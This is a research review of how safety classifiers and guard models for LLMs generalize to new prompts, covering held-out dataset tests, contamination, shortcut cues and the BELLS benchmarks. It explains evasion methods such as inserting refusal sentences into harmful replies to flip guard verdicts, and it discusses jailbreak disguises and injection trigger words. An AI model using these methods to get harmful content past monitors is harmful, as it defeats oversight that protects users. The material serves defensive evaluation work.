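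Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing can still overestimate a classifier's accuracy when a dataset similar to the held-out one stays in training. Holding out AdvBench and HarmBench together, rather than separately, lowered detection on the pair from about 71% to 45%. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts, all harmless, had exact copies in another dataset, so training included copies of some held-out harmless prompts.

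Part of the accuracy lost on held-out datasets comes from a poorly set classification threshold. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across these datasets, and an operator would not know it in advance. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 for all the held-out datasets raised the pooled F1 from 0.793 to 0.848.

### How bad an AUC of 0.9 can be

A follow-up by David and Fomin (2026), *Prompted to Discriminate*, compares the harmful prompts from each held-out dataset with the same pool of harmless prompts. This makes the datasets easier to compare, because a low score can't come from unusually difficult harmless prompts in one dataset. David and Fomin used 13 datasets, nine of them with harmful items, and probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. They caution that differences between the separately trained probes still affect the absolute values.

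The probe's average AUC was about 0.90 on Llama, 0.94 on Qwen and 0.92 on Gemma. But when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught on average only 31%, 30% and 18% of the harmful ones. AUC can be high despite this because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator could use.

David and Fomin improved these results by adding a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised AUC by up to about four points and average detection at the 1% threshold to 50%, 35% and 42%. Detection stayed low in the worst cases. On Mosscap, it was 3.8% with Gemma and fell to 0.5% with Qwen.

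Probes trained on a single harmful dataset do much worse. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new items from those two datasets, but they caught between 0% and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench, depending on the model and the training set. The best result for Llama-3.1-8B was 29.0%, compared with Fomin's 42.8% after training on 16 datasets. The studies differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that more varied training data helps somewhat.

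### Do text classifiers lose as much?

Developers usually train guard models on far more varied safety data than these probes had, and that training changes the language model itself, so the gap for guard models may differ in size from the gap for probes. The closest evidence comes from text classifiers that researchers trained themselves.

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected prompts from nine public sources. They split the prompts once at random and once by source, with four sources used for training and the other five held out for testing.

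| Classifier | Detection, random split | Detection, sources held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 95.5% | 47.9% |
| Word-frequency classifier (SVM) | 95.5% | 27.0% |
| Mamba-130M, fine-tuned | 95.6% | 97.5% |

Gemma is a small general language model, so its fine-tuned version is the closest of the four to a guard model. It lost 31 points, and the word-frequency classifier lost 69. Mamba seems to be an exception, but its training curriculum included a general jailbreak collection that may have covered the five test sources. When Gemma was trained on a random sample of all nine sources, instead of with the five held out, its F1 on the same test set rose from 0.795 to 0.997. That increase probably overstates the benefit of training on a source, since about 70% of the test prompts would have been in the random training sample.

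The training sources are mostly elaborate jailbreaks, while the test sources include AdvBench, HarmBench and other collections of plain harmful requests. Majhi and colleagues therefore measured the effect of changing both the task and the source. The test set has only 100 harmless prompts, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* reports a much smaller loss. Its DeBERTa detector was trained on 18 datasets that included plain requests and several styles of attack. On nine held-out datasets, its AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.976 and its detection rate from 96.3% to 91.0%. The same type of encoder lost 48 points in the tests by Majhi and colleagues. The loss evidently depends on how much the training data resembles the held-out data, so no single figure describes it.

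The same detector's F1 fell further, from 0.97 on the familiar dataset to 0.67 on the held-out one, mostly because only 3.5% of the held-out prompts were harmful. If harmful prompts had been as common there as in the familiar dataset, F1 would have been about 0.88.

The benchmark also includes defences that its researchers did not train. These serve as an accidental control, because the split between familiar and untouched datasets was not based on their training. Vicuna-13B, an older open generalist model instructed to vet prompts, had a detection rate of 84.7% on the familiar datasets and 51.9% on the untouched ones, while its false-positive rate rose from about 36% to 63%. Llama Guard 2's detection rate fell from 73.3% to 49.7%. The untouched datasets must have been harder for these models, so a lower score on new data doesn't by itself show that a classifier has overfitted to old data.

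### Ten guard models on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten released guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts put a request in a plausible setting, such as a security audit, academic research or a family emergency. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by just 6.5 points, which Young takes as a sign of better generalisation.

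Young suggests benchmark contamination as a possible cause of the large falls, but says the experiment can't prove this. Contamination means that test items, or close copies, were in a model's training data, so a high score partly reflects memorization.

Accuracy on the two sets isn't directly comparable because the new set has 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones, while about 38% of the public set is harmless. (The 38% assumes that the stated total of 510 harmless prompts in Young's dataset table is right, although the table's entries add up to 610.) A guard that passes nearly everything would get more than a third of the public set right and almost none of the new one. Young also gives each guard's overall accuracy on harmful prompts, so the detection rates can be worked out for each set. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

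| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection, public | Detection, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's loss of accuracy reflects a real drop in detection, since it misses about two thirds of the new harmful prompts but only a tenth of the public ones. Llama Guard 3 shows no clear drop in detection, so the mix of prompts can explain its whole 26-point loss of accuracy. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B detects only about half of the harmful prompts in each set. Its small gap between the sets is little reason to choose it, since Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B does about as well on the new prompts and far better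 on the public ones.

Contamination is only one possible reason for the falls that remain. The new prompts also differ from the public ones in subject, wording and definition of harm. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and Young appears to count a "safe" verdict on it as an error. In another, a customer pleads for a late refund because their grandmother has died. A shop might want its chatbot to refuse that request, but a general-purpose guard has no obvious reason to flag it. Young reports almost perfect agreement on the labels (a kappa of 0.89), so the annotators applied the same standard, but the guards may not have been trained on it.

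Young's results for the public prompts also suggest that guards do not simply memorise published prompts. The ten guards' average error rates were 9–28% across the categories of JailbreakBench but about 55% on two collections of jailbreaks, even though one of those collections dates from 2022 and 2023. Qwen3Guard does well on the older jailbreaks, perhaps because its developers trained it on similar attacks. That would be ordinary training and would help against similar attacks in future, unless the training data included the test prompts themselves.

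The instruction format affects some guards' accuracy. Young gave each model its own system prompt, then tested seven formats on five of the models. Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy varied by only one point, so a poor format is unlikely to explain its drop on new prompts. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a spread about half its reported gap between public and new prompts.

Two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. When a prompt asked for a sample fake news article for a journalism class, Granite wrote one about coffee causing immortality. Young suspects that the models revert to their earlier training as chat assistants, and describes the failure as a new way for attackers to obtain harmful text. In most products, though, software reads the guard's output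 and the user never sees it, so the practical problem is a missing verdict. The consequences depend on whether the system blocks or allows a prompt without a verdict. Granite's other results suggest that it often gave no verdict. It judged 49.9% of harmful prompts correctly and, according to Young, let through only 12.5%, which leaves more than a third unaccounted for.

### Finding contamination and testing fairly

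Developers can check for contamination if they have the training data. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, did so for a Polish safety classifier by matching texts. They found 899 of the 900 items of a public benchmark, PL-Guard, in their training pool and excluded that benchmark from their evaluation. Another benchmark, with 520 items, had no exact matches. Exact matching misses paraphrases and translations, so finding no matches is weaker evidence than finding some. Outsiders usually can't run this check on a commercial guard model, because they don't have its training data.

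To measure the loss in accuracy fairly, a researcher would keep the test prompts fixed and change only the training data. They would train the same guard model twice, once with a given source and once with that source replaced by an equal amount of other material with the same share of harmful items. Neither training set would include the test prompts. The researcher would choose the thresholds for both versions before the test and report detection and false-positive rates separately.

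Outsiders who can't retrain a guard could write new prompts that match the public ones in subject, length, style and share of harmful items, and label both sets under one policy. A generalist judge should also classify both sets, which none did in Young's study. If the guard's detection rate fell 40 points from the public prompts to the new ones and the judge's fell 30, harder prompts would probably explain most of the guard's drop, and about 10 points would need another explanation. The 10 points could be an underestimate, because the judge may also have seen the public prompts in training.

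## Surface cues that safety classifiers learn instead of harm

A classifier that has learned to recognise harm should lose little accuracy when harmful text comes from a new source. The losses on held-out datasets suggest that many classifiers rely partly on surface cues, such as a word, stock phrase or format that happened to accompany one label in training. Researchers have good evidence that refusal phrases and trigger words influence classifications in this way, but much weaker evidence that such cues explain the losses on held-out datasets.

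### Why training rewards a cue

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right, so position identified them as well as shape did. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their positions.

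They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same source but fails on data from elsewhere. Ordinary training rewards any feature that separates the classes in the training data, even if it is unrelated to what defines them.

WildGuard's training data contains a feature of this kind. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, counted the labels on its 21,286 replies to harmful prompts:

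| Reply to a harmful prompt | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 10,651 |
| Not a refusal | 8,341 | 2,294 |

A model that ignored the content, passed every refusal and flagged every other reply would label 18,992 of these replies correctly, or 89%. Treating refusal wording as a sign of harmlessness gives the right label for all 10,651 refusals, because none of them is labeled harmful. GuardReasoner's training set is almost as lopsided, with only 114 of its 19,750 refusals to harmful prompts labeled harmful.

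The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes misleading correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. The correlation between refusals and harmlessness has both origins. Most refusals are harmless, but developers also tend to use a safety-trained model to write the harmless replies and a model without such training to write the harmful ones. As a result, the data rarely includes replies that decline and then give the harmful answer. By the survey's definition, a correlation becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Researchers can't determine this from the labels alone, so they have to experiment on the trained model.

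Toxicity classifiers had the same problem before chatbots were common. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues found that the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in a Wikipedia training set but in only 0.5% of all its comments. Classifiers trained on that set gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing the word. Adding harmless text with such words to the training set reduced the bias. In 2021, Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck, a set of targeted tests, and found that newer hate-speech detectors were still too sensitive to particular keywords and often flagged posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

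### Refusal sentences in harmful replies

Feng and colleagues tested whether guard models use the refusal cue by inserting a one-sentence refusal into harmful replies from two test sets, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences on nine guard models. As a control, they inserted three other sentences, including a statement that the capital of France is Paris.

Their failure rate for a position s in the reply (start, middle or end) is

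failure rate(s) = (1/|H|) Σ max flip(x, p, s)

The sum runs over the harmful replies x in the set H, and the maximum is over the three refusal sentences p. Flip is 1 if the guard flagged the original reply but passes the altered one, and 0 otherwise, so a reply counts as a failure if any of the three sentences flips it. Suppose a guard flags 70 of 100 harmful replies. One sentence flips 10 of them, another flips 15, including 5 of the same replies, and the third flips none. In total, 20 replies flip, so the failure rate is 20%, and the guard would catch only 50 replies if someone picked the worst sentence for each. Replies that the guard originally missed can't flip, so the failure rate can't exceed the original detection rate.

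With the sentence at the start of the reply, the nine guards had these results on WildGuard's test set:

| Guard model | Detection, unaltered | Failure rate, refusals | Failure rate, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
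| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The refusal sentences undid more than half of WildGuard's correct detections, lowering its detection rate to about 30%. The control sentences had almost no effect on it, so the refusal itself must be responsible. For the 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, refusals caused a loss only about two points larger than controls did, and most of the lost detections may result from adding any sentence at all.

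Some failure rates were higher when the refusal came at the end of the reply. On the test set of Aegis2, NVIDIA's safety dataset, they were 59.4% for WildGuard and 39.1% for Llama Guard 3 1B. Feng and colleagues ran the controls only at the start of the reply, so it's unclear how much the refusal itself contributed to the failures at the end.

WildGuard seems to respond to more than a single keyword. A bare "I cannot" flipped its verdict from harmful to harmless on 4.6% of the harmful replies, a complete refusal flipped 21.4%, and a complete refusal with an apology flipped 37.7%. A fragment of the refusal sentence that contained no refusal flipped none. A guard can also start to treat a reply as harmless without reclassifying it as a refusal. WildGuard's separate refusal verdict stayed the same in 38% of its flips, and Qwen3Guard 8B's stayed the same in 81%.

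The two Nemotron guards, which barely react to refusals, were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe replies, many of which explain a danger, offer other help or change the subject instead of simply declining, so it gives a guard more examples of harmless replies that don't look like plain refusals. This is consistent with the training data causing the shortcut, but the guards also differ in their underlying models and labels. A cleaner test would retrain WildGuard with a few thousand harmful replies that contain refusals, which would fill the empty cell in the table of counts.

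Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable. The smaller version of GuardReasoner had a failure rate 6.3 points higher than the larger version, averaged over both test sets and all three positions. The gap was 7.5 points for Llama Guard 3 and 7.0 for Qwen3Guard. Size can't be the main factor, since WildGuard has 7 billion parameters and failed more often at the start of a reply than any of the three small guards.

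### Switching off part of the guard

Feng and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards. They attached a switch to every attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, and to every neuron in the layers between. They trained only the switches, mostly on 300 cases in which a refusal sentence had flipped a correct verdict. The components left on had to reproduce the guard's correct behaviour, and those switched off had to reproduce the mistaken verdicts by themselves. A penalty kept the switched-off group small. They then permanently disabled this group, which was 0.7% of the components in Qwen3Guard 8B and 8.6% in WildGuard.

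Across seven guards, excluding the two Nemotron models, the average failure rate for refusals at the start of a reply fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. WildGuard's fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. The switches had been trained only on refusals at the start of a reply, but they also helped with refusals in the middle and at the end, and on two other datasets. GuardReasoner had the highest remaining failure rates, at 11.7% for the 1B version and 8.5% for the 8B version.

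Part of the gain may come from the guards becoming stricter, because a guard that flags more readily is harder to flip. The published F1 scores and detection rates imply that the false-positive rate on unaltered replies rose from about 6% to 12% for Llama Guard 3 1B and from about 2% to 3% for WildGuard. Qwen3Guard 8B provides the clearest evidence of a gain without added strictness, since its failure rate fell from 6.0% to zero while its false-positive rate stayed near 5%.

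The shortcut isn't fully separate from the rest of the guard, either. Disabling only neurons in WildGuard stopped refusals at the start from flipping any verdicts, but it also lowered the guard's F1 on ordinary replies from 75.9 to 41.6. The tests of the repaired guards reused the three refusal sentences used to train the switches, so they show that the repair carries over to new positions and datasets, but not that it works on refusals worded differently.

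### Trigger words in harmless text

Refusal wording makes harmful text look harmless, but some words have the opposite effect. Many prompt injections tell a model to "ignore" its instructions, and a detector trained on them may flag a programmer who asks whether to ignore a warning. Li and Liu built a test for such false alarms, called NotInject (*InjecGuard*, 2024; later published as *PIGuard*, Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary prompts, had a language model and three people with security expertise remove the irrelevant ones, and kept 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each with one, two or three of these words.

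| Detector | Flagged, ordinary harmless text | Flagged, NotInject | Detection, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o (generalist) | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama-2-chat (generalist) | 39.0% | 23.6% | 31.1% |

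ProtectAI v2 gives better evidence of trigger-word bias than Prompt Guard, because its false-positive rate was three times as high on NotInject as on ordinary harmless text. Prompt Guard's result on NotInject is more striking, but it also flagged almost three quarters of the ordinary text. The comparison isn't exact for either classifier, since the ordinary text comes from other datasets and differs from NotInject in more than trigger words.

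Li and Liu's own detector, InjecGuard, uses the same kind of small encoder as ProtectAI v2. They trained it once, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens, then retrained the detector from scratch with those sentences in the training data. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while attack detection rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. A standard method that discourages shortcuts during training cut false alarms about as much, but attack detection fell to 65.5%.

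This is essentially Dixon and colleagues' remedy, since it adds harmless examples containing words that had appeared mostly in harmful examples. The measured improvement may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training sentences and the NotInject test from the same kind of instruction. InjecGuard may partly have learned what that model's harmless sentences look like.

A developer can easily make the bias worse, as Li and Liu found in another experiment. Before the repair, they had added 435 generated examples to the training data, including injections hidden in emails, tables, web pages and other formats that had been rare in it. Detection rose by 6 points, but false alarms on NotInject rose by 11.

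The words that cause false positives depend on what a classifier has learned to detect. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports NotInject results for guard models trained to detect harmful subject matter. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 4 of the 113 with three. The worst guard, Granite Guardian, flagged 12 of those 113. The same guards did much worse on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of them and Qwen3Guard 8B 20%. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5%, but it was also less accurate on the ordinary test sets.

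Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, likewise report that guard models rely on keywords associated with their training labels and lose accuracy when those keywords change. A main model fine-tuned to resist prompt attacks can have the same bias. Li and colleagues (2026) found that inserting one trigger token into harmless text raised such a model's false refusals by up to 50%.

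### The position of a cue and the prompt behind a reply

Lek and colleagues argue that shortcuts come from the training objective. An ordinary guard model learns to predict one word, the verdict, so any fragment of text that predicts the verdict is good enough. Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, instead hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can restore them under each label. The score is

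s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

and a positive score means "unsafe". Every hidden word contributes to the score, so the model can't base its verdict on one phrase quite so easily. In the standard setting, it hides three different selections of words under each label and so has to process the text six times.

Lek and colleagues put the decisive harmful words at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and padded the rest with increasing amounts of harmless filler. Several ordinary guards became much less accurate when the harmful words came early in a long prompt, while LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best F1 wherever the words were. The researchers attribute this to most guards processing text from left to right, with each token drawing only on the tokens before it, whereas LLaDA-Guard uses the words on both sides.

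They also revealed prompts to the guards a tenth at a time. Ordinary guards often jumped from near-certain "safe" to near-certain "unsafe" when a suspicious phrase appeared. Such a jump can be correct, because one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. An example about credit card details is more worrying, because moving the phrase to another place in the prompt could reverse the verdict.

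A guard meant to judge a reply may also be influenced by the user's prompt. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged was higher by 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 30.8 for WildGuard, 20.8 for Llama Guard 3, and 6.0 for LLaDA-Guard. A guard could therefore block a proper refusal because the user's request was dangerous. Blocking a refusal does no great harm, but such errors would distort any study that uses the guard to count how often a chatbot gives unsafe replies.

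Guards should take some account of the prompt, since "Yes, that would work" is harmless after a question about glue but may be harmful after one about poison. The test assumes that its safe replies stay safe after any prompt. This is reasonable for refusals but less so for vague answers.

NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which have separate instructions for prompts and replies, showed almost no such leakage. Developers can apparently avoid most of the problem with a better input format, without a new training objective. ShieldGemma's score of zero is less impressive because some versions of it flag very few replies of any kind.

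The evidence for the new objective is also incomplete. When Lek and colleagues made LLaDA-Guard predict the verdict directly, using the same weights, its average F1 was about four points lower. But they had trained those weights for reconstruction, and they compared accuracy on ordinary test sets, not sensitivity to position or prompt. The gains on the two sensitivity tests could come from the objective, two-way reading, or both.

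### Features that depend on one dataset

The tests so far check for a cue that someone already suspects. Fomin looked for unknown cues in the probes that lost 8 to 17 points of AUC on held-out datasets. Raw activations are hard to interpret, so Fomin first passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each stands for one recognisable concept, such as role-play or garbled characters. A linear classifier then gives each feature a weight.

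The retention of feature j is

rⱼ = min over i of ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

where wⱼ is the feature's weight after training on all 18 datasets and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset i. If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, about 1.9 when most datasets are left out, but 0.1 when one particular dataset is missing, its retention is 0.05. Nearly all of its influence depended on that dataset.

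Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 of 50 for Gemma-3-27B (44%). For Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active clearly more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, so a developer who compared only those frequencies would have mistaken them for real signs of harm.

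A separate classifier used the same features to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% by chance. The probes could therefore have used the source dataset as an easy shortcut, but this result doesn't show that they did. Any useful representation of text would separate office emails from attempts to extract a password, because they differ in subject.

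If dataset identity were the problem, suppressing it should help on new datasets. Fomin tried seven repairs, the last on Gemma and the others on Llama:

| Repair | Change on held-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Training against an opponent that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight (inverse of size) | −1.0 |
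| The same, with the inverse square root of size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless items | 0.0 |
| Setting the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to closing the gap. Removing the 16 directions is the most informative failure. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points), so the directions that identify a dataset must also carry some information about harm. The average also doesn't show large changes on individual datasets. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and fell by 34 on InjecAgent.

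In Fomin's own experiment on Llama, removing all 14 shortcut features changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, which is the strongest evidence against blaming them for the gap. Fomin attributes this to other features making up for the missing ones, and the paper accordingly doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, so many others could encode the same dataset cues. The 14 features may also never have mattered much. A feature's weight can shrink when a dataset is left out simply because a similar feature takes over, so low retention doesn't prove that a feature was misleading.

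Changing the text itself is a more direct test. In *The Illusion of Intent*, linear probes for harmful prompts had an AUC of 1.0, which fell below 0.10 after the researchers removed the telltale vocabulary. The probes clearly depended on particular words. But removing useful information alone should have left the AUC near 0.5. An AUC below 0.10 means that when a harmless prompt was compared with an altered harmful one, the probes scored the harmless one as more harmful over 90% of the time. The test therefore exaggerates what would happen if an attacker merely avoided a few words.

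### Generalist judges on the same tests

A generalist judge wasn't trained on WildGuard's labels, so it can't have learned the refusal shortcut from them. It may still have learned a similar shortcut, because developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, which usually makes a refusal the approved answer. Feng and colleagues tested only guard models, as did Lek and colleagues in their tests of position and prompt leakage, so their results don't show whether replacing a guard with a judge would remove these weaknesses.

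Li and Liu also ran the trigger-word test on generalists. GPT-4o flagged 13.3% of the NotInject sentences, about the same as the repaired InjecGuard and far less than ProtectAI v2. It had some advantage, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote the sentences and screened them for anything that resembled an injection. Llama-2-chat, a much weaker model, flagged 23.6%, but it flagged even more of the ordinary harmless text. So a generalist isn't necessarily accurate, but neither of these two shows ProtectAI v2's jump in false alarms from ordinary harmless text to sentences with trigger words.

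Leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't apply to a judge with no safety training set, but the judge's verdicts can still depend on surface wording, including the wording of the operator's instruction. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four instructions for detecting injections hidden in other material. Across the four, the detection rate ranged from 11% to 93% and the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 18.9%. The instruction with the highest detection rate gave the model the role of a security analyst, and with it the judge flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. A fair refusal-cue test for judges would therefore need several instructions, each applied to the same replies with and without the added sentence.

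## Detecting jailbreaks that were not in the training data

Jailbreak wording is a surface cue too. Most jailbreaks in a training set carry harmful requests, so a classifier can do well by recognising role-play, strange spelling or orders to ignore all rules, without learning what the user wants. Such a classifier will miss attacks in unfamiliar wording and flag harmless requests that resemble familiar jailbreaks. In BELLS-O, most generalist judges make both mistakes less often than the specialists built to detect attacks. However, BELLS-O didn't test the strongest guard models on these prompts, and two of the specialists beat every generalist at detecting prompt injections.

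### Harm and disguise

A request can be harmful or harmless, and its wording can be plain or disguised. A detector of harm and a detector of disguise agree on only two of the four combinations:

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | A question about how to burgle a house. Only the harm detector flags it. | A question about how to make pancakes. Neither detector flags it. |
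| Jailbreak wording | The burglary question inside a role-play. Both detectors flag it. | The pancake question inside the same role-play. Only the disguise detector flags it. |

Some detectors flag any request that is harmful or disguised. They classify three of these four requests correctly but wrongly flag the harmless pancake question because it is disguised as a role-play.

An operator may not mind that mistake, since few honest users write jailbreaks. If the main model reliably refuses plain harmful requests, blocking every disguised request could even be a sensible policy against unskilled attackers. But some features of jailbreaks also occur in innocent text. Novelists write role-play, programmers paste encoded strings, and many people write in languages that count as a jailbreak technique only because models handle them poorly. The mistake also matters for future attacks, because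 a detector that flags the pancake question is reacting to the wording and may well miss a harmful request in wording that wasn't in its training data.

### The first BELLS benchmark

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) built BELLS, the predecessor of BELLS-O, around this distinction in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. The benchmark has 990 plain prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful. It also has more than 5,000 disguised variants in three families: simple text transformations such as encodings, story and role-play templates, and prompts rewritten by an attacking model. They compared five specialist products with six general models prompted as judges.

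The score is

BELLS score = ¼ (detection, disguised) + ¼ (detection, plain) + ½ (1 − FPR)

where the FPR covers only plain harmless prompts. A program that flags everything scores 0.5, and so does one that flags nothing.

The published results table seems to have its two detection columns the wrong way round, because the rates headed "adversarial" match the paper's category-by-category results for plain prompts. The score gives both rates the same weight, so the error doesn't affect it. With the columns swapped back, some of the results are:

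| System | Detection, plain | Detection, disguised | FPR, plain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo (product) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard (product) | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard (product) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
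| Prompt Guard (product) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

All six general models scored higher than any of the five products. The best product, NVIDIA's NeMo, is GPT-3.5 with an elaborate instruction, so it is closer to a generalist judge than to a trained specialist.

LLM Guard detected no plain harmful requests in nine of the 11 harm categories, including hacking and weapons of mass destruction, and Prompt Guard detected none in six. Both recognised some sophisticated jailbreaks but almost none that used simple encodings. The general models struggled with prompts that an attacking model had rewritten, though BELLS has only 60 harmful prompts of this kind.

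LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are attack detectors, so it seems unfair to mark them down for letting plain harmful requests through. Mariaccia and colleagues defend this scoring on the grounds that a real filter has to deal with many kinds of misuse, and that testing products outside their niche encourages vendors to state what they cover. That is a good reason to warn buyers against relying on LLM Guard alone, but it doesn't show that specialist training makes a detector worse at detecting attacks. If the score left out plain harmful requests and gave equal weight to the detection of disguised requests and the false positive rate, LLM Guard would rise from ninth place to fourth, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large.

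Fourth place would probably overstate LLM Guard's performance, though, because the score also leaves out harmless requests in jailbreak wording. Mariaccia and colleagues excluded these because they think jailbreak wording makes even a harmless request ambiguous. As a result, a classifier that perfectly detected jailbreak wording and nothing else would score 0.75, no matter how many of these harmless requests it blocked. In a separate analysis, they found that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard separated harmful from harmless content poorly, especially in prompts with jailbreak wording.

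GPT-4's first place should also be treated with some caution because the model supplied the dataset's initial labels. Two human experts reviewed those labels, but Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may still have had a slight advantage.

### Harmless requests in jailbreak wording

In BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues labelled every disguised prompt by the harmfulness of the request inside it. They built their own dataset of 6,406 prompts by disguising 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests with 13 techniques. They added 9,069 prompts from BET, a tool that stacks several techniques, and two public collections, WildJailbreak and In-the-Wild. They tested 14 generalist judges and five specialist detectors trained to spot jailbreaks or prompt injections.

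| Classifier | Kind | Detection, disguised | FPR, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated detector | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| PIGuard | Dedicated detector | 72.7% | 58.5% |
| LLM Guard | Dedicated detector | 63% | 50% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Dedicated detector | 52% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | Generalist | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Generalist | 88.2% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Generalist | 86.4% | 12.5% |
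| GPT-5 mini | Generalist | 81.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Generalist | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Generalist | 68.2% | 6.1% |

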